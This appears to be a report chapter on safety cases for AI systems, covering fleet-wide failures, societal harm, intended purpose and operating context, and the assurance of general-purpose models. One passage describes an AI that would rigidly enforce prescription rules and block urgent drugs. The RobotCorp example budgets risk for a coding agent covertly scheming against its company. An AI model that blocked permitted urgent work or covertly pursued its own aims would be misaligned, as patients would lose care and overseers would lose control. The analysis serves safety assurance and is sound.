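A thousand cars running the same software may all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. In *Science of Safe AI*, the report of a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop, Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) list scale among the things that determine how much harm an unsafe action does. They say that one bad driver will do less harm than a fleet whose vehicles all act unsafely because of a problem in their decision-making AI. They make this point briefly while discussing how safety depends on context, and they give no measurements, but simple arithmetic supports it.

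Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of failing dangerously on any given day. If the failures are independent, two or more cars will fail on the same day about once in 5,500 years. If the failures all have a single cause, the whole fleet will fail together about once in 2,700 years. The expected number of failures and each car's chance of failing are the same in both cases.

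Real fleets fall somewhere in between, because a shared fault usually causes harm only when something triggers it. A faulty update might disable the brakes of every car on the same morning, which would be a societal risk. Other faults are in every car but cause deaths one at a time. Uber's test car, for example, could not correctly classify a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. If a whole fleet had that weakness, the deaths might be years and hundreds of miles apart. No single event would kill 50 people, but people who often cross mid-block would face a higher individual risk in every city the fleet served. A developer therefore has to check a shared fault against both the F-N curve and the individual risk of the group it affects.

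The F-N curve also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose a bad update causes 50 fatal crashes in 30 towns over a weekend. The crashes fall within the part of the curve that HSE's limit covers if they are counted as one failure, but not if they are counted as 50 accidents. HSE wrote its criterion for a "single major industrial activity", which can be a site, a pipeline or a railway line carrying dangerous goods, but it did not consider software. Counting by cause seems better for a fleet, because one safeguard, such as releasing updates to a few cars at a time, could prevent all 50 crashes. However, the public might not react to scattered crashes as it would to an explosion, which is another reason to treat HSE's figure as a rough comparison.

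Identical copies do have an advantage, since one corrected update can repair them all and an operator can withdraw a whole fleet at once. Habli and colleagues mention that Cruise's robo-taxi operations in San Francisco came to a halt in 2023 after a series of pedestrian injuries. To rely on this in a safety case, the developer would need evidence that someone would notice the fault quickly and that the cars could stop safely, but there would be no time for either if the fault disabled every car within minutes.

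A fault in a general-purpose model can affect many products. If a model's bad medical advice gave each of 50 million users a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a year, each user's risk would be at the edge of what HSE considers broadly acceptable, but about 50 users would die each year. HSE recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society won't accept.

### Harm to society as a whole

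All three measures start with injuries to particular people. In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) argues that AI can also harm the interests of society at large. Smuha defines harm as wrongfully setting back an interest and distinguishes three kinds. Individual harm affects an identifiable person. Collective harm is the sum of the harms to the members of a group. Societal harm affects an interest of society and goes beyond that sum.

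Smuha's main example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. Each person it wrongly singles out suffers individual harm, and the collective harm is the sum of these individual harms. The system also damages the interest that everyone, including people it never scans, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Smuha's two further examples are the use of personal data to manipulate voters, which threatens democracy, and opaque software that guides officials' decisions, which can weaken the rule of law.

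Societal harm in this sense differs from societal risk. An explosion that kills 50 people scores high on an F-N curve, but software that leaves officials unable to justify their decisions might not appear on the curve.

The difference affects whether a change counts as an improvement. Suppose a benefits office handles 100,000 claims a year and wrongly rejects 2,000 of them. It adopts software that cuts that number to 1,000, but nobody can explain the software's decisions. The harm has halved if it is counted person by person. Yet officials can no longer account for the legality of any decision, including the 99,000 correct ones, and a rejected claimant has less information to use in an appeal. Smuha adds that a human check may offer little reassurance, because officials with a large backlog may see a thorough review as just a source of delay.

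Individual complaints are unlikely to reveal such harm. People may not know that an AI system has affected them or be able to prove it, which Smuha calls the "knowledge gap problem". Each person's loss may also be too small to make a challenge worthwhile (the "threshold problem"), and people may consent to a practice that benefits them even though it harms others (the "egocentrism problem"). Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies because pollution can also do damage that no individual can demonstrate. Smuha recommends mandatory impact assessments, independent public monitoring and a right to go to court without proof of individual harm.

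An engineer might object that such harms are too diffuse for a safety case. Damage to democracy has no agreed unit and no equivalent of HSE's 1 in 10,000 limit, and an election result has so many causes that a developer could hardly isolate the effect of one system. Smuha concedes that AI's effects on societal interests are less tangible than its effects on individuals and harder to put into legal terms. Even for deaths, HSE found no agreed way to weigh the death of a child against that of an elderly person, or to allow for an especially dreaded cause such as cancer.

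Regulators have acted on concerns that risk figures didn't capture. Four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, and three years later Britain began licensing providers of certain adventure activities. The historical risk of death was low, and governments normally reserve such licensing for activities like storing explosives or running nuclear plants. HSE attributes the decision to the very high standard of care that society expects from organisations that take young people on adventures.

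The objection is convincing against a claim as broad as "this system does not harm the rule of law", which no test could settle, but it is much weaker against a specific claim about what the system does. The benefits office could claim that an official can see the reasons for every rejection and has time to overturn it, and support this with records of how long reviews take and how often officials disagree with the software. These records would show whether one known way of weakening the rule of law is under control, though they would not prove that the rule of law is intact. The claim could go in the safety case or in a separate assurance case for ethical acceptability, but it is more important that someone has to defend it.

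### Identifiable people and large-scale harm

Developers of AI for a particular sector usually make safety arguments about identifiable groups, such as a hospital's patients or a city's pedestrians. Safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, focus on very large-scale harm. Habli and colleagues describe this work as assessing whether a model endangers society and whether people can control it. A main concern is that someone might use a model to attack computer systems or make biological weapons.

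*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) limits its proposal to catastrophic risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption to the social and political order. It does so partly because AI companies' own safety frameworks already focused on such risks. Buhl and colleagues also consider frontier systems among the most likely to pose severe risks, and expect them to need new methods of assurance. There is also a practical argument for the limit, because when anyone with a free account can use a model for almost anything, its developer can't describe each person at risk the way a hospital can describe its patients.

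Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case, which they do not claim would be sound. In it, a risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. This is 100 times stricter than the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year that comes from extending HSE's line to 1,000 deaths. No test could directly measure a probability this small, so the argument relies on showing that the model lacks the capabilities it would need to cause serious harm, even if it tried.

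Such a threshold can limit disasters very strictly without counting everyday harm. A model whose bad advice led to 500 separate deaths a year could meet it. So could a model that seriously disrupted political life without killing anyone, although Buhl and colleagues include such disruption in their definition of catastrophe.

Habli and colleagues call the work on large-scale risks "significant and essential" but see major gaps in how it connects with the more immediate harms that arise when companies build general-purpose models into products. A sector case can address those harms because it has a definite setting. In healthcare, for example, its author can trace a hazard to a particular patient, compare the risk with that of existing treatment, and ask clinicians whether a safeguard would work on the ward. Habli and colleagues note that narrowly focused studies can offer stronger and more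 detailed evidence, though it remains disputed how far anyone can assure a model without a defined use.

A sector case also leaves out some risks. A hospital can show that its diagnostic assistant is safe for patients, but it cannot find out whether a stranger could use the same underlying model to plan an attack. It also cannot see that 300 other hospitals rely on that model and would all miss the same kind of tumour. The model's developer is better placed to investigate both problems, but would need each hospital to report how it uses the model and what goes wrong.

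## Where, how and by whom will the system be used?

An office delivery robot may be safe while it carries parcels but dangerous once staff use it to carry boiling soup down the same corridor. Lawyers, designers, drug regulators and car makers all have terms for a system's use and surroundings. People often confuse these terms, partly because two of the fields use the same phrase.

| Term | Field | What it describes | Example |
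|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | EU law on AI | The use for which the provider offers the system | Carrying parcels between offices |
| Context of use | Usability standards | Users, tasks, resources and environment | Busy staff loading the robot by hand in a crowded post room |
| Context of use | US drug regulation | A model's role and scope in answering one question | A risk score that helps doctors decide which trial volunteers can go home |
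| Operational design domain | Driving | The conditions in which a driving function is meant to work safely | Dry motorways in daylight |

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions (*Article 3*, European Commission online text). Evidence of that intention includes sales material as well as the instructions and technical documentation. If the office robot's manual mentions only parcels but its brochure shows it carrying coffee, carrying hot drinks is arguably part of its intended purpose.

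Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. For example, someone will probably try to ride on a mobile robot. Forbidding this in the manual gives little protection. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe the order that a European machinery standard sets: designers first remove the hazard if they can, then add protective devices, and only then rely on information for the user. A weight sensor that stops the robot when someone sits on it is therefore better than a warning sticker.

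The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the new text relies on both ideas. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider may not sell a system intended for this, or one without adequate safeguards that makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. The maker of a general image generator therefore can't avoid the ban just by leaving this use out of the generator's stated purpose.

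The amendments also make intended purpose more important in deciding which systems count as high-risk. A component now has a "safety function" if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Software used only for convenience or efficiency, and not for safety, does not count as a safety component. That could tempt a provider to describe its product as a convenience, but an AI system also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider calls it.

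Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, although its definitions have applied since February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For AI in machinery, which would include many factory robots, the European Commission must instead add requirements to the separate machinery law, which are also due to apply by August 2028.

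A customer can take on the provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose. In a hypothetical example from CEE Legal Matters, Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its AI assistant, but someone at another company uses it to screen CVs anyway. That company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. The July amendments require the original provider to give a new provider documentation and technical access, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The company might then have to show, without Microsoft's help, that its CV screening is safe.

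Adler and Klaes similarly distinguish between two safety cases. In one, the manufacturer claims that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. In the other, the company operating the system claims that it is acceptably safe as that company actually uses it. Someone has to check the difference between the intended and actual use.

### Two meanings of "context of use"

ISO 9241-11, the international usability standard, defines the context of use as the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and the technical, physical, social and organisational environment. For a hospital infusion pump, the user might be a nurse in gloves who needs to start an urgent drug. The resources include the pump and a colleague who is free to check the dose, and the environment includes alarms from the next bed. A safety case needs this broad definition because a change in any of these can make a mistake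 more likely, even if the pump works as before.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, uses "context of use" much more narrowly. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI models that produce information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, and sets out seven steps for judging whether a model's output is credible. According to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*, the steps start with the question of interest and the context of use, meaning the model's role and scope in answering that question. The later steps are to assess the risk of relying on the model and plan the evidence accordingly.

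Suppose a company is testing a drug that occasionally causes a dangerous reaction several hours after the dose, and needs to decide which volunteers can safely go home the same day. If it relies only on a model's score, nothing else would catch the model's mistakes. If a doctor also examines every volunteer, the same model needs less supporting evidence. The question and the model are the same in both cases, but the context of use differs. A description of the context of use in this sense would not have to mention the noise on the ward or the length of the doctor's shift, although both matter in the usability sense.

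The FDA guidance isn't binding and still appears to be a draft. The US health department's database lists it as a draft, as did *The FDA* (Davies, 2026) in February. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain. A final version may have a different title, because under a presidential order the FDA now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (FDA, 2026).

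### The operational design domain

Car makers describe the domain in which a driving function is meant to work, meaning conditions such as road type, speed and weather. The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues uses the more general term "operational domain model" and cites a taxonomy that the US road safety agency built from more than 50 sources. The taxonomy includes sample domains for particular functions, such as automated driving on highways. Each function has its own domain, so one car may have one domain for traffic jams and another for parking. The developer does not vouch for a function's safety outside its domain.

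A system can fit its operational domain, intended purpose or context of use without fitting all three. When the office robot carries soup along its usual corridor, it is inside its operational domain but outside its intended purpose. When it carries a parcel across an icy car park, it is serving its intended purpose outside its operational domain. If an untrained temporary worker loads a parcel for it to carry down the corridor, the purpose and domain may both be right, but the context of use has changed. A safety case that relies on only one of these descriptions could miss two of these problems.

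### Defining the operating context in SACE

Stage 1 of SACE consists of four activities for describing the operating context and arguing that the description is good enough. Version 1.1, issued on 27 July 2026, mainly changed a later stage on verification.

Engineers first define the system's autonomous capabilities, meaning what it does without direct human control. They start from a concept agreed with the relevant stakeholders, such as a set of use cases. Often only part of the system's task is autonomous. In one of SACE's examples, an office robot delivers small packages but can't load or unload them, so it relies on a person to load them safely. Defining the capability only as "the robot delivers packages" would leave out that person's responsibility. If a person has to monitor the system and step in, the definition must also include who is responsible for what.

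The engineers then define the operational domain model. They list every element of the surroundings that could affect whether the system can use its capabilities safely, including things unrelated to its task, such as a cleaner's bucket that a delivery robot must avoid. The limits of the capabilities and of the domain depend on each other, so engineers usually alternate between defining the two. They must also validate the model by checking that its scope and level of detail are appropriate, and record the results.

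Many of the assumptions that belong in this model are easy to overlook because they come from the technology. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by their body heat, which works only if enough heat passes through their clothing. The manufacturer might therefore have to restrict what workers wear as a condition of use, and a description of the building alone would not reveal that need. A robot that swerves around people also depends on assumptions about how fast they move and what might hide them from view.

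In the third activity, engineers describe the operating scenarios. A scene is a snapshot, such as a robot in an office corridor shared with staff. A scenario is a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events, such as the robot and a person approaching the same blind corner from opposite sides. The office's domain model might list corridors, corners and people but not show this danger, which comes from the order and timing of events. Hawkins and colleagues want a range of experienced stakeholders to review the scenarios, and they suggest using simulations to help reviewers picture them. Engineers can also compare the scenarios with data from systems in operation.

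That comparison is hard to make for a new product. SACE covers work done before a system goes into service, when the only operating data may come from trials or from similar systems elsewhere. Trials can also miss some situations. For example, a robot tested in one company's offices might never have operated during a fire drill.

The last activity is to build the argument, whose top claim is that the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. In one branch, the engineers argue that the system can use its capabilities safely everywhere in the domain. They must show that they have included every relevant element and described each one in enough detail. If the office has glass doors, a model with no doors omits a relevant element, and a model that lists the doors but not their material lacks detail. In the other branch, the engineers argue that they have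 identified all the relevant scenarios, using the validation report as evidence.

### Unknown scenarios inside the domain

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the purpose of the domain with a diagram. A large area stands for every scenario that could happen in the real world. Inside it, one region contains the scenarios that the engineers know about and another contains those within the scope of the domain model. The two regions overlap only in part, which gives four combinations:

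| | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers can assess it and add safeguards | The claim of safe autonomous operation does not cover it |
| Unknown | The claim covers it, but nobody has assessed it | The claim of safe autonomous operation does not cover it |

Unknown scenarios inside the operating domain are especially dangerous because the developer's safety case assures the operator that the system is safe there, yet nobody has checked whether these scenarios are hazardous or added safeguards. In one such scenario, a pedestrian crossed mid-block in front of Uber's test car on the kind of road where Uber meant to test it. Scenarios outside the domain can also kill people, so the developer needs a separate argument for what happens when the system leaves it.

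Developers can shrink the dangerous region by discovering more scenarios or by narrowing the domain. A shuttle operator who doesn't know how the vehicle will cope with a street market could study markets or keep the shuttle away on market days. Narrowing is usually quicker, but it makes the system less useful and works only if the operator can enforce the limit.

Neither method eliminates the region. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street, which is hard to reconcile with an argument that the list is complete. In an open environment, the claim can only express confidence that few important scenarios are missing. They therefore also want autonomous systems to be resilient, meaning able to adapt safely to events that nobody anticipated.

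A trial can give only limited confidence that the list of scenarios is complete. Suppose a robot works for 1,000 hours without encountering a scenario missing from the list. If missing scenarios turn up at random at a constant rate, the trial shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per 1,000 hours. A fleet of 100 robots working ten hours a day would work 1,000 hours daily, so it could still encounter up to about three unlisted scenarios a day on average. The trial can't show whether most of these would be harmless.

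### How much detail is enough?

An office robot's domain model has to specify what walls and doors are made of. Hawkins and colleagues point out that some sensors, such as lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can't detect a wall or door made of translucent material. If the model lists only "walls" and "doors", a robot that relies on lidar could drive into a glass partition in a building that matches the model.

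Adding such detail everywhere multiplies the combinations, as with the shuttle bus, and each one takes time to test. Suppose the engineers start with one kind of wall and five elements that have two variants each: doors (open or closed), lighting (bright or dim), floors (dry or wet), people (absent or present) and the robot's load (empty or full). That gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. They then make the model more realistic:

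| Element | Variants | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Walls | Solid, glass, mirrored | 3 |
| Doors | Open, closed and solid, closed and glass | 3 |
| Lighting | Bright, dim, low sun through a window | 3 |
| Floor | Dry, wet, carpeted | 3 |
| People | None, one walking, one pushing a trolley, a group | 4 |
| Load | Empty, full | 2 |

There are now 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 648 combinations. At ten minutes per trial, testing each combination once would take 108 hours, compared with a little over five hours for the simpler model. Adding one more element with three variants would raise the totals to 1,944 combinations and 324 hours. These totals cover only static conditions, and many scenarios could take place under each combination.

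Engineers can reduce the number of combinations to test by separating elements that don't affect each other. If walls, doors, lighting and people affect only what the robot detects, they give 108 combinations. If floor and load affect only how quickly it stops, they give another 6, for a total of 114 instead of 648. This assumes that no element affects both detection and braking, but a wet floor could affect both if it reflects the laser. The safety case should state the assumption so that a reviewer can challenge it.

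A change in the robot's design can also make an adequate model too coarse. Glass may need its own entry for a robot that relies on lidar, but perhaps not for one that also has ultrasonic sensors and has passed tests with glass. If the manufacturer later removes those sensors, the engineers may have to add glass to the model even though the building hasn't changed.

### An intensive care unit on paper and in practice

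People's work is harder to describe than their physical setting because it often differs from the written procedure. Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, studied how staff gave intravenous drugs in a 20-bed intensive care unit at an English teaching hospital. The unit wanted to know how automated and autonomous technology might help. It had roughly one nurse per patient, paper prescriptions, and pumps programmed with the rate, time and dose.

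Between September 2018 and May 2019, clinicians from the unit met about once a month with specialists in safety, hospital IT and human factors (the study of how people work with equipment and each other). They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which breaks work into functions, such as ordering a drug or programming a pump, and traces how variation in one affects the others. They built a model with 38 functions and looked for places where staff faced conflicting demands and had to adapt.

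Formally, a nurse should have a complete written prescription before giving a drug. In an emergency, however, the doctor may order the drug aloud and write the prescription afterwards. A nurse may also keep an infusion going when it is due to be reordered and no doctor is available. As safeguards, two nurses should hear a spoken order for a high-risk drug, nurses record what they have given, and they have to make sure that the written order follows.

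Furniss and colleagues found similar adaptations elsewhere. Some patients receive 10 to 20 infusions at once through a limited number of lines, and some drugs can't share a line, so nurses have to decide which to give first. Rules can also conflict. A nurse is not supposed to leave the patient but is also expected to go and double-check a colleague's infusion.

| What should happen | What staff sometimes do | What an AI that enforced the rule might do |
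|---|---|---|
| A written prescription comes first | Act on a spoken order, or continue an infusion until a doctor can reorder it | Block an urgent drug or let a running infusion stop |
| A second nurse checks before the infusion starts | Check briefly, afterwards or not at all, depending on the risk and on who is free | Delay the drug or draw a nurse away from another patient |
| The drug runs at its normal speed | Run it faster, after considering the effects, to make room for another | Reject the speed and hold up the next drug |
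| The access point is in good condition | Use a poor one if delaying a vital drug would be worse | Refuse to use the only line available |

Furniss and colleagues warn that a design enforcing the prescription rule, so that no drug could be given before a formal written prescription, "could be disastrous in urgent cases". The other entries in the last column extend their reasoning. Habli and colleagues connect the study to the operating context in an AI safety case and raise the same concern about an AI that requires an electronic prescription.

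An AI that only gave advice could also fail. If it checked for dangerous drug combinations by reading prescriptions, it would miss a drug that a nurse had just given on a spoken order, and might then approve a second drug that reacts badly with the first. To avoid this, it would have to read up-to-date nurses' records of the drugs they had given.

In SACE's terms, a spoken order is a scenario inside the domain of any AI that manages infusions on this unit. Developers who had read only the written procedure would not know about it, but every nurse on the unit probably would. Engineers are unaware of many scenarios only because nobody has asked the people who know about them, which is a good reason to have nurses review the scenarios alongside managers and software specialists.

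The study does not show that the staff's adaptations are safe. A faster infusion or a skipped check might save one patient and injure another, and Furniss and colleagues deliberately did not judge whether each adaptation was desirable. They excluded ordinary errors, such as giving the wrong drug, and did not count how often staff departed from procedure or compare the results for patients. They also studied only one unit, and a single nurse was the clinician most closely involved in the analysis.

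Before deciding whether to build a staff workaround into the AI, a developer should find out how often it happens and what would replace it. Suppose staff on a unit start 200 infusions a day, and 2 per cent of them are urgent and have no written prescription. An AI that enforced the rule requiring a prescription would block four urgent infusions a day. One alternative is an emergency override that lets the nurse start the drug at once, records who ordered it and reminds the doctor to write the prescription. The safety case would then need evidence that nurses can use the override quickly under pressure and don't come to use it for routine drugs.

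## What is the system, and can a general-purpose model be assured without a defined use?

An AI that manages drug infusions depends on a pump, a prescription record, nurses who can override it and perhaps a language model that another company trained. Whoever writes its safety case can't prove that all of these will work, so they draw a system boundary, which separates what the case assures from what it only relies on or leaves out. This is harder when the system contains a general-purpose model, because the developer built the model without one final use in view and doesn't know how a hospital will use it. The hospital also can't see how the model was made.

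### Drawing the boundary

The case needs an argument and evidence for everything it assures, such as the software that calculates the infusion rate. It may also rely on things it does not assure, such as the hospital's power supply, but its conclusion then holds only while they work. The claim does not cover anything out of scope, which might include a deliberate attack on the hospital's computers. Someone has to address those risks elsewhere or accept that they remain unaddressed.

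An author can make a safety case easier to argue by moving a difficult part out of what the case assures and into what it relies on, but this doesn't make anyone safer. For example, the care-home robot's case relied on a carer standing within reach of the stop button. A reviewer should therefore ask who, if anyone, has checked each thing the case relies on.

The boundary also has to cover time. Many companies change their software every few weeks, so the author must state which changes the claim allows, which require new evidence and when the claim expires.

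### RobotCorp's coding agent

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) draws such a boundary for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants to develop its robots' software faster by using a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 model. The agent is an AI that writes and submits changes to code. The company already has an adequate safety case for code that people write, so the new case deals with the new ways the agent could cause harm.

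| Status | What RobotCorp puts there |
|---|---|
| Assured | Gemini 2.5 as RobotCorp has configured it, with its permissions and the software that runs it (the "scaffold"); controls on its code and its other activity; changes that help the robots withstand harmful code |
| Relied on but not assured | The base model as Google supplies it; the internet and wider network; RobotCorp's corporate functions; laws and regulators; the person who makes the decision |
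| Within the top claim but argued in separate cases | Harm from human malice; harm from the agent's mistakes |
| Out of scope | Full assurance of RobotCorp's cybersecurity |

Gemini 2.5 appears in the table twice because RobotCorp assures only its own configured copy. RobotCorp can test what the agent does with its particular permissions and scaffold, but it can't inspect how Google trained the model. It also makes no claim about how the same model behaves for anyone else.

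The top-level claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one casualty or a loss of more than $10 million. Barrett and colleagues allocate half of this probability, 1 in 20,000, to human malice. They split the rest equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues an aim that conflicts with RobotCorp's intentions. They develop only the argument about scheming. Even a complete and convincing argument about scheming would account for only a quarter of the permitted probability, and the top-level claim would fail without arguments about malice and mistakes.

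The three-month limit affects how strict the claim is. If RobotCorp renewed the claim three times to cover a full year, and the risk was at the maximum allowed in each three-month period, the chance of unacceptable harm from the year's use would be about 1 in 2,500. RobotCorp also counts harm over the whole life of the products that the agent helps to make, and a robot that leaves the factory in the second month could injure someone years later. The three-month limit therefore seems to apply to how long the agent may work.

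RobotCorp identifies the agent by its model version, scaffold and permissions. The claim covers updates during the three months, but if any of these three items changes, such as in a move from Gemini 2.5 to 2.6, the agent may only propose code changes, not add them to the product, until RobotCorp has revalidated the new configuration. This rule works only if RobotCorp knows about the change. A supplier that hosts a model on its own computers could alter it without changing its name, which is one reason François and colleagues think open tools and models help developers guard against unexpected updates.

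Barrett and colleagues first considered RobotCorp's original plan to use Gemini 2.5 generally across the company, and found that they could not make a case for it. They then restricted the agent to the product development team and widened the system boundary to include the software development process, how the organisation learns and the robots' surroundings. The wider boundary gave them more places to put safeguards.

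The example shows how to draw a boundary, but it is weak evidence that anyone could make such an agent safe enough. A team of four worked on it for 12 weeks but gathered no evidence for the new controls and had no derivation for the 1 in 10,000 target. By the end, the case supported only a decision to pay for further work, not a decision to start using the agent.

### How the BIG argument joins the parts

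RobotCorp's case relies on a base model that somebody else would have to assure. Habli and colleagues propose a structure for connecting cases of this kind, the Balanced, Integrated and Grounded (BIG) argument. It has four types of argument:

- The ethics argument is that the system's benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. It builds on the PRAISE pattern.
- The system argument is that the whole system is safe in its setting, including the people who work with it. It builds on SACE.
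- The purpose-specific model argument is that a model trained for one task meets the safety requirements that the system places on it. It builds on AMLAS, a method that covers a model's data, training, testing and deployment.
- The general-purpose model argument is that the model's capabilities do not cause unacceptable outcomes. Its evidence comes from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave.

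The ethics argument is at the top, and one or more system arguments support it. An aviation service, for example, might need one system argument for its ground equipment and another for its aircraft. Each system argument rests on arguments about the models in that system. A company that adapts a general-purpose model to a particular task can link the purpose-specific argument to the general-purpose one. If the adapted model looks up documents, such as a hospital's drug guidelines, before it answers, the company can justify that feature in the purpose-specific argument.

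Habli and colleagues show how a risk to patients can lead to a change in a model's training. Their example is a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for people with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can make blood pressure dangerously low or high, or disturb the heart's rhythm. The original model recommended a large change in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for clinicians treating the same patients. The engineers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and retrained it with a penalty for large changes. The rate fell to 8 per cent, still above the clinicians' rate. The test did not measure whether patients would do better, but readers can trace the change in training to the injury it was meant to prevent.

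A hospital that buys access to a general-purpose model usually can't retrain it in this way. It has to rely on instructions to the model, external checks and whatever the developer has shown about it. Safety arguments for general-purpose models are also the least developed part of the BIG argument. Habli and colleagues say that research on them is at an early stage and has not yet had independent scrutiny.

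### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call the safety of a system in its setting "downstream" safety. An engineer starts from a hazard, such as the syringe pump running at the wrong rate, and works out which faults could cause it. "Upstream" safety concerns the model itself. Its developer tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, regardless of which product uses the model.

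One of the car industry's standards lets makers analyse a part as a "safety element out of context", before they know where it will go. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice, even for an electric motor. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Analysing all the possible arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model can go into far more products than a motor can.

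McDermid and colleagues note that engineers working on physical systems may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations, whereas tests of language models have found that tens of per cent of attempts to get round their safeguards succeed. They observe that this success rate looks very far from acceptable, but that whether it is acceptable depends on the context of use. They still see value in upstream work, because some capabilities could do great damage in many settings. They compare these capabilities to an aircraft engine that breaks apart and cuts the power, hydraulic and fuel lines around it.

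Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, takes a stricter view. A developer or customer who plans to use a general model in several fields must assess the risks of each intended use. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and that nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf argues that evaluating a model for all conceivable tasks at once would be equally unproductive, and instead extends the operational design domain used by car makers to AI in general. This domain would cover the field of application, the people involved, how harm could arise, the groups legally protected from discrimination, and the organisation's assets.

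A defined task also gives testers something to measure the system against. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, points out that engineers can calculate the accuracy of narrow AI because they fix its task in advance. A general-purpose model's open-ended answers have no settled standard of correctness.

François, Khlaaf and colleagues describe safety as a property of the system at least as much as of the model. They compare a general-purpose system to a hammer, which someone can misuse on purpose or handle carelessly. Their view does not require a separate assessment for every intended use. They also consider the safety of the base model crucial, and describe choosing the right model as the first step in building an application.

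Buhl and colleagues accept that a safety case needs a context but argue that the context can be very broad. A developer can define it by who can access the model and how. In their sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model through the developer's interface, and an AI assistant flags suspected violations of the usage policy to staff. Releasing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would be a different context because anyone could then run and modify a copy.

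They would also have the developer state how long the case remains valid, what it assumes, which uses it excludes and which changes, perhaps further training or wider access, require an update. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and surrounding software, plus some additional training. Once the model improves beyond these allowances, the developer has to prepare a new case.

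Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty with this approach is assessing every possible risk scenario individually, which is virtually impossible when people can use a model for anything. They think developers may have to limit safety cases to specific applications as models become more capable, unless assessment methods improve enough to support a broad scope.

### One model as a chatbot and a clinical tool

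Suppose a developer offers a model as a public chatbot, and a hospital uses the same model to draft each patient's list of take-home medicines. A doctor checks each draft. The model leaves out an item in 1 of every 1,000 lists it writes, whatever the subject.

In most chatbot conversations, the mistake does little harm, because the missing item may be a pair of socks on a packing list. If the hospital discharges 200 patients a day, the model leaves out a medicine about once every five days. If the doctors catch 95 per cent of these omissions, one reaches a patient roughly every 100 days. The hospital can learn very little from the error rate until it knows which medicines are missing and how reliable the doctors' checks are. This supports the view of McDermid and colleagues that downstream analysis is necessary. Their upstream tests apply to both products, since the chatbot could help someone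 make a weapon whether or not a hospital also uses the model.

Khlaaf's rule works well for the hospital, which can describe the task, the users and the patients, but it is much harder to apply to the chatbot. The paper gives 17 sample fields of application, including health, law and finance, and the chatbot probably gives advice in most of them. A developer could assess all 17 and still miss a use it didn't intend, such as planning an attack, unless it also assessed misuse. However, the difficulty may be a reason to restrict the chatbot, since bad legal advice can harm people even if the risk is inconvenient to assess.

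François and colleagues recommend looking at whole systems. Seen this way, the chatbot can be the more dangerous product for the same task, because people paste their own medicine lists into it and no doctor checks the result. If users did this a million times a month, the model would leave out a medicine about 1,000 times. François and colleagues also mention a real case in which general-purpose speech-to-text software added invented treatments to patients' records. The same error in a podcast transcript would probably harm nobody.

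A broad safety case like the kind Buhl and colleagues describe would suit the chatbot's developer for a claim about catastrophes. The developer could test whether the model can give serious help with a biological weapon, and a convincing negative result would apply to every user with the same access. The case would be of little use to the hospital. A developer might even exclude medical diagnosis from its scope, which is one of Buhl and colleagues' examples. They add that the developer may then have to explain how it will prevent people from using the model for diagnosis. For a public chatbot, a line in the terms of service would be poor evidence that the developer can prevent this.

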